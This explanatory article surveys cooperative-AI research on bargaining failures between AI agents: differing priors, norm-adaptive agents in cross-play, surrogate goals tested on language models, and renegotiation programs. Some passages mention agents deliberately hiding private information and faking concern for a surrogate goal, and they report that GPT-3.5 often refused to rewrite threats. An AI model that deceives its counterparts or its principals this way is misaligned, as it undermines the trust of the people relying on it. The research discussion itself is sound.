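Agents that start with different priors often come to agree as they see more evidence. But Clifton showed in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) that they can fail to agree when two explanations of an agent's behaviour predict exactly the same actions. Statisticians call such explanations unidentifiable.

One example is the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if the Responder rejects, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer resembles carrying out a threat, because it hurts the Proposer but also leaves the Responder worse off. People often reject low offers in experiments. They may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or want a reputation for refusing bad deals in case they play again.

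Clifton assumes that the Responder considers any offer below 40% of the pot unfair. Accepting an unfair offer *s* is worth *s* − F to the Responder, where F measures how much the Responder dislikes unfairness. Rejecting it is worth I, the benefit the Responder expects in later games. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if *s* is greater than F + I.

In the fairness model, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05, and in the reputation model these values are swapped. F + I is 0.2 in both, so under either model the Responder accepts an offer of 25% of the pot and rejects an offer of 10%. An observer who starts out thinking the reputation model is nine times as likely as the fairness model will still think so after watching a million games.

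The difference matters when a Proposer meets the Responder in a game that both know to be their last. The Responder then has no reputation to protect, so the term I drops out and the Responder accepts any offer above F. Under either model, the Responder accepts an offer just over 0.15, which leaves the Proposer about 0.85. An offer just over 0.05 would leave the Proposer about 0.95, but the Responder accepts it only if the reputation model is true. If the Proposer gives that model probability P, the low offer has an expected value of about 0.95P, which is more than 0.85 when P is above about 0.895.

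Suppose the fairness model is true but the Proposer gives the reputation model a probability of 0.9. It makes the low offer, the Responder rejects it, and both get nothing. The Proposer risked 85% of the pot for an expected gain of half a percent of the pot, though its calculations were correct. If it had given the two models equal probability, it would have made the safe offer. Clifton acknowledges that he chose a lopsided prior to get the bad result, but no amount of the same data would have corrected that prior.

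A single observation from a game that the Responder knows to be a one-off would distinguish the two models, because the Responder would accept an offer of 10% under the reputation model and reject it under the fairness model. Such an observation is hard to get from an agent that knows others are watching. If future opponents can see how it responds, rejecting the offer builds its reputation, so the game isn't really a one-off. Clifton notes that agents sometimes deliberately act in ways that hide their private information. More explanations can also fit the same behaviour when other agents are involved, because each may be modelling the others.

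He suggests choosing agents' initial priors carefully and making sure agents can reason over many explanations that fit equally well. The Proposer in his example already weighs both explanations correctly, so only a different prior would have helped it.

### Agreeing on how to form beliefs

Principals could avoid the problem by designing their agents to form the same credences from the same public information. In the threat example, both agents would calculate the same probability of commitment from everything they had both observed. The Threatener would commit and the Target would give in if that probability was above 0.5.

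Clifton's post suggests a version that requires less agreement. The principals choose a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a credence fits the data, and in high-stakes encounters their agents use the credence with the lowest score. Suppose both agents have seen the same 20 threats, and in 12 of them the threatener turned out to be committed. If the loss function is squared error, the credence with the lowest score is 12/20, or 0.6. Both agents use it, so the Target gives in and the Threatener does not carry out the threat.

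Asking the agents for their credences and averaging the answers wouldn't work, because both have reasons to lie. Suppose each has a credence of 0.7. If the Threatener reports 0.7, the Target can report 0.1 and bring the average down to 0.4, which is too low for a threat to succeed. The Threatener, in turn, has an incentive to overstate its credence.

An agreed formula removes the reports, but the principals may then argue about how much of the record it should count. If only four of the last ten threateners were committed, a rule that counts just those ten gives 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the Threatener makes no threat. One principal gains from the longer record and the other from the shorter one. Clifton warns that trying to agree on such quantities could create a "regress of bargaining problems". He suggests asking a trusted third party to estimate them from public data, but the principals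 would then have to agree on whom to trust. They might find it easier to agree on a formula or a third party before they know whose agent will be making the threats.

The fairness and reputation models fit every observation equally well, so the principals can't use a loss function that measures only fit to choose between them. They would also need to agree on how to break ties, which amounts to agreeing on a prior directly.

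Even with a procedure available, the agents have to decide when to use it. Clifton speculates that a Threatener might want to if it thinks its guess about the Target is likely enough to be dangerously wrong. But a Threatener that is confident in its guess of 0.7 expects to gain 5 from its threat, so it sees no reason to use the procedure. The Target may hesitate too. With a credence of 0.3, it expects −3 from refusing a threat. Under the procedure, it gets −5 if the shared credence is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so it prefers the procedure only if the chance of the higher result is less than 60%. Clifton leaves it to future work to determine when agents should use such a procedure.

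### Is this just a matter of not knowing one's partner?

In the comments on Clifton's post, Rohin Shah, who had worked on the earlier research into AI systems that play with people, questioned the whole framing. He agreed that the problems were hard, but saw both as cases of a simpler one, that the best action depends on who your partner is, which you may not know. He thought talk of priors and equilibria added little, since the post proved no theorems, and that it might encourage solutions that depend on agents playing optimally, which real agents won't do.

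Shah also doubted that both agents could have complete beliefs about each other. If A has beliefs about B, and B has beliefs about A, then A must have beliefs about itself, which he thought was usually impossible. Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that game theorists avoid this by giving all the agents beliefs over one set of possible worlds, which include the agents' own memories. The agents must agree on which worlds are possible, but they can disagree about how likely each one is. If their priors differ, "what A believes that B believes about A" is still well defined, though the agents may have to reason through many layers of beliefs. A common prior lets them skip most of this reasoning. Clifton agreed, and added that having to specify that common prior creates the prior selection problem.

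Clifton replied that the formalism was valuable because there were things to prove, for example about how to construct learning equilibria, the stable sets of deployed agents in his model. He expected this work to lead to useful methods, though he didn't yet call his own practical. He and Shah agreed that the formal version is useful for showing that the problem remains even when everyone reasons perfectly. Dennis thought the two framings suggested different tasks for developers, who can try to coordinate their agents' priors in advance and try to make agents that cope when this hasn't happened. He thought both were sometimes necessary, and said he would distrust a remedy that failed even for optimal agents.

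The threat example partly supports Shah. The damage comes from the Threatener's mistake about the Target's credence. If the Threatener knew that credence, it would never threaten a Target that was going to refuse, even if the credence was inaccurate or the Threatener didn't share it. Shah similarly said that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. But his description doesn't show that only overestimates of the Target's credence are dangerous, or that the Target may still pay even if the Threatener makes no mistake.

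Shah's broader description also covers cases other than differing priors. Clifton notes that agents may model their interaction as different games, which researchers call a hypergame. Harsanyi's method can handle a lot of uncertainty about the rules. If a player may lack some strategy, for instance, the model can include it with a payoff so low that the player would never use it. But this works only for possibilities that the other players have thought of.

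Suppose the Threatener and the Target share a credence of 0.7 and both know it. The Threatener believes there is only one demand, and expects the Target to pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 7. The Target believes this is the first of two demands and that paying now means paying again later, for a total loss of 10. It therefore refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat. A procedure for agreeing on credences wouldn't have helped, because the agents already agreed on the only probability in the model.

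## Can AI agents avoid these failures without an agreement made in advance?

Developers may fail to agree on a welfare function or a prior before their agents meet. They could instead build agents that recognise a clash of principles and adapt to it. They could also accept that some clashes will happen and try to make them less harmful.

### When separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues introduced the idea of normative disagreement and tested it on small reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They compared self-play, where agents play with partners they trained with, to cross-play, where agents play with partners that trained separately.

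Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour makes that other player lose 2. The players therefore do best together by leaving each other's coins alone.

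The other two games are bargaining problems with unequal payoffs. One is the repeated version of the concert game in which Bach gives the players (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives them (2, 2). The other is a modified Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Both players must step onto a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff, but one player gains more from them than the other. A more equal arrangement lets the player who gains less sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

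The researchers used two learning methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent considers how a change in its strategy will affect what its opponent learns next. It isn't given a welfare function. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an agent learns one strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another for punishing. It cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Some of these tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, while others maximised an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

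To avoid favouring either principle, the researchers scored each result under both and kept the higher score:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(result) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(failure)]

Here *w* is a welfare function. In the concert game, attending Bach together scores 1 because it has the largest sum of payoffs. Attending Stravinsky together also scores 1, because it is the best outcome under the inequity-averse function. Going to different concerts scores 0.

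In the two games with one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents in the concert game came closest to Clifton's story of two AI teams, because different training runs of the same algorithm settled on different concerts and agents from different runs failed to meet.

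The evidence from LOLA in the modified Coin Game is weaker. Nearly all the LOLA agents learned the more equal arrangement, so the researchers labelled those with slightly less equal outcomes "utilitarian", and pairing the two groups did little extra harm. The researchers also discarded some runs, including those in which tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the sum of payoffs in the concert game learned the equal outcome instead. Discarding runs makes the contrast between principles sharper than it might be among agents that developers deploy.

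### Checking for disagreement before punishing

The tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining problems. In the concert game, they could respond only to defection and didn't count a mismatch as defection, so they kept going to different concerts. In the modified Coin Game, they mistook an attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which hold a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. Such an agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner appears to follow a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour it still classifies as defection after this check. The table gives the cross-play scores in the modified Coin Game.

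| First agent accepts | Second accepts sum only | Second accepts inequity-averse only | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent maximised the sum and the second was inequity-averse, they scored only 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91.

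With the principles swapped, the score was 0.92 even though neither agent was flexible, probably because of how the game is designed. An inequity-averse agent that gains less from Cooperation coins will take some Disagreement coins, and a partner that maximises the sum will punish it. If the inequity-averse agent gains more, its partner collects only Cooperation coins. The partner then takes less than the inequity-averse agent would allow, so neither agent has a reason to punish the other.

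In the concert game, norm-adaptive agents failed only when their sets had no welfare function in common. So developers don't have to choose the same welfare function, as long as their sets overlap. But adapting was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because each tit-for-tat agent knew its partner's rewards, and the researchers had written both the short list of welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them.

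Language models don't reliably solve these problems without help, though they might not need such a list because they can discuss principles in words. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the concert game, tied with the Prisoner's Dilemma for the lowest welfare.

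### Why flexibility invites exploitation

If one agent accepts several principles and its partner accepts only one of them, they follow the partner's. Suppose player 2's agent in the concert game accepts both principles, while player 1's accepts only the sum. They go to Bach, where player 2 gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get at Stravinsky. Player 1's developer therefore gains by leaving the inequity-averse function off its list, and player 2's developer has a similar reason to leave off the sum. If both do this, the lists no longer overlap and both players get nothing.

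If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, they average (3, 1.5). The choice between a flexible and a stubborn agent is then a game of Chicken:

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design can't remove this tradeoff between robustness and exploitability. Their argument uses the fact that a player in cross-play can't get more than the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. Suppose player 1's agent follows an equilibrium in which both go to Bach, and player 2's agent follows one in which both go to Stravinsky. Player 1 gets 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium. Because it is an equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2 against player 2's part of it, whatever strategy player 1 uses. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't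 get more than 1, its payoff in the Bach equilibrium.

Two agents that keep going to different concerts get 0 each, so both could do better, up to (2, 1). But suppose player 1's agent gave way often enough for player 2's Stravinsky agent to average 1.5. Player 2 would then do better by deploying that agent than by going along with Bach and getting 1, so Bach would no longer be an equilibrium. An agent this accommodating gives others a reason to exploit it, even if the agents can communicate.

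The paper states the limit for any two equilibria, but the reasoning holds only if each agent follows the equilibrium that its own side prefers. In Chicken, for example, if each driver follows the equilibrium in which they give way, both can do better than the lower of their two equilibrium payoffs. This exception matters little here, because the problem comes from agents that each insist on the equilibrium they prefer.

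Agents that punish each other can also end up well below this limit, as in the earlier Chicken example, where the two agents followed conflicting patterns of giving way.

### Surrogate goals

If some clashes are unavoidable, developers can try to make them less harmful. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed having an agent adopt a surrogate goal, something its principal doesn't care about, and treat threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what the principal values. For example, a business owner might tell an agent to care as much about a rival burning $100 of its own money as about the rival spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn money instead, and carrying out that threat wouldn't harm the business.

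Clifton applied this to the game between the Threatener and the Target. The Target appoints a representative with a surrogate goal, which takes the Threatener slightly fewer resources to attack. Each cell gives the payoffs of the Target, the representative and the Threatener, in that order.

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | Don't threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
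| **Refuse** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

Whatever the representative does, the Threatener does at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal. It gets the same 5 if the representative gives in, and loses 1.9 instead of 2 if the representative refuses. The representative considers both threats equally bad, so it is just as likely to give in as before.

Suppose again that the Threatener overestimates the Target's credence, makes its threat and is refused. The Threatener still carries out the threat, but the Target loses nothing instead of 10. A surrogate goal therefore limits the damage from mismatched priors without requiring the two sides to agree on one. It doesn't prevent extortion, because the Target still loses 5 if its representative gives in.

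This works only if the Threatener believes that the representative cares about the surrogate goal. The Target has a reason to fake that concern, since it would lose nothing by having its representative refuse every threat against the surrogate goal. A Threatener that suspects this will threaten the true goal instead. Clifton suggests that the Target could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others. This might let the Target prove that its representative has the surrogate goal without revealing how the representative will respond to a threat.

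Even a credible surrogate goal may affect behaviour before anyone makes a threat. A principal that expects its agent to deflect threats can take a harder line in negotiations, because it has less to lose. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. Other agents may refuse to cooperate with the surrogate goal if they expect it to lead to higher demands. One answer is to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, so that the agent making that decision really cares about the threats.

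Clifton also raises the possibility of a regress, in which the Target adopts a second surrogate goal to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the Target could end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate goal.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A successful agent would give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

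The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all released by early 2024. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. This made the test harder to set up, so the researchers wrote more detailed instructions to correct it before they introduced the surrogate goal.

The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt, and it worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, then decided how to respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model making the decision never saw that the real threat was harmless. If it had, it might have refused to give in.

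Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, matched the intended responses slightly better still. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In one version, they trained it on money-burning threats paired with its own earlier answers to ordinary threats. This worked well even though the answers never mentioned surrogate goals.

The researchers also checked whether the models now tried to stop money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. Across 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. Simple prompting changed it by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it didn't. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats and produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

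The experiment shows that developers can get a model to treat two threats alike, but it doesn't test whether a threatener would believe that the model does so. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play that leaves every player at least as well off as the original way of playing, however the original would have turned out. Replacing a war with a lottery is another. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10 to each, the first would win a war with probability 60%, and each would lose 3 in the fighting. The expected value of war is 3 for the first country and 1 for the second, while a lottery with the same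 odds gives them 6 and 4. The countries can use the lottery without agreeing on a fair division, but they have to agree on the odds, which is hard if they have different priors.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when self-interested players would choose such improvements. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) for Slot 1, (1, 3) for Slot 2, (1, 1) for Slot 3, and (0, 0) if the assistants fail to agree.

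Players that can read each other's code can still clash, because they choose their programs at the same time. If player 1 expects player 2's program to give way to any program that always demands Slot 1, its best choice is to submit a program that does so. If player 2 reasons the same way about Slot 2, the programs demand different slots and the players don't meet.

A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as a default and checks whether the other player's program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults ran. If the defaults would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, the players take it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. For example, both programs might replace a clash over Slots 1 and 2 with a meeting in Slot 3, which gives each player a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

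But the players may prefer different improvements, and then they face the original bargaining problem again. To solve this, DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

They argue that each player has a reason to include certain outcomes. In the scheduling game, if lotteries between slots are possible, the efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and give each player at least 1. After a clash, player 1 can safely offer every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. Player 2 gets no more from these than it would from conceding Slot 1, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. Player 2 can make the matching offer, in which player 1 gets exactly 1. The two sets overlap at (1, 1), although neither player had to know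 in advance that the other would choose that point.

If player 1 also offered outcomes that gave player 2 more than 1, player 2 might stop accepting Slot 1 and hold out for one of those. This is why each player is guaranteed only its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe that outcome as the player's least preferred trade.

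The value of this guarantee depends on the game. When two players divide a dollar, giving the whole dollar to either player is efficient, so each is guaranteed nothing, the same as if they failed to agree. In Chicken, each player is guaranteed the payoff from giving way, which is much better than a crash. Renegotiation is therefore most valuable when failure destroys something, the kind of failure that worries Clifton most.

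The result depends on what the players believe about each other. Each must be certain that programs that never renegotiate won't treat it worse for being willing to, and that adding the safe offers to its set won't make the other player withdraw any of its own offers. DiGiovanni acknowledges in the agenda that the first belief could be wrong. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against every agent that is willing to, seeing them as easier targets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling as another obstacle, since an agent might opt out to look aggressive.

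The published algorithm also has a flaw. It makes the safe offer to any program that can renegotiate, no matter how much that program demands, so the other player has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks the algorithm could make the offer only if the other player doesn't do this, but hasn't yet formally confirmed that this repair works.

The model also assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly and verify what it would have done in other circumstances. Nobody can yet do this with a large neural network. Some advance coordination is still needed, because the programs must recognise each other as able to renegotiate and use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is a pure coordination problem. A player that dislikes the rule can compensate by changing its set of offers, so neither player has a reason to fight over which rule they use.

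No published experiment seems to have tested renegotiation programs or norm-adaptive agents on language models. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, and plans to test whether they recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimated in 2026 that research on safe Pareto improvements amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs.
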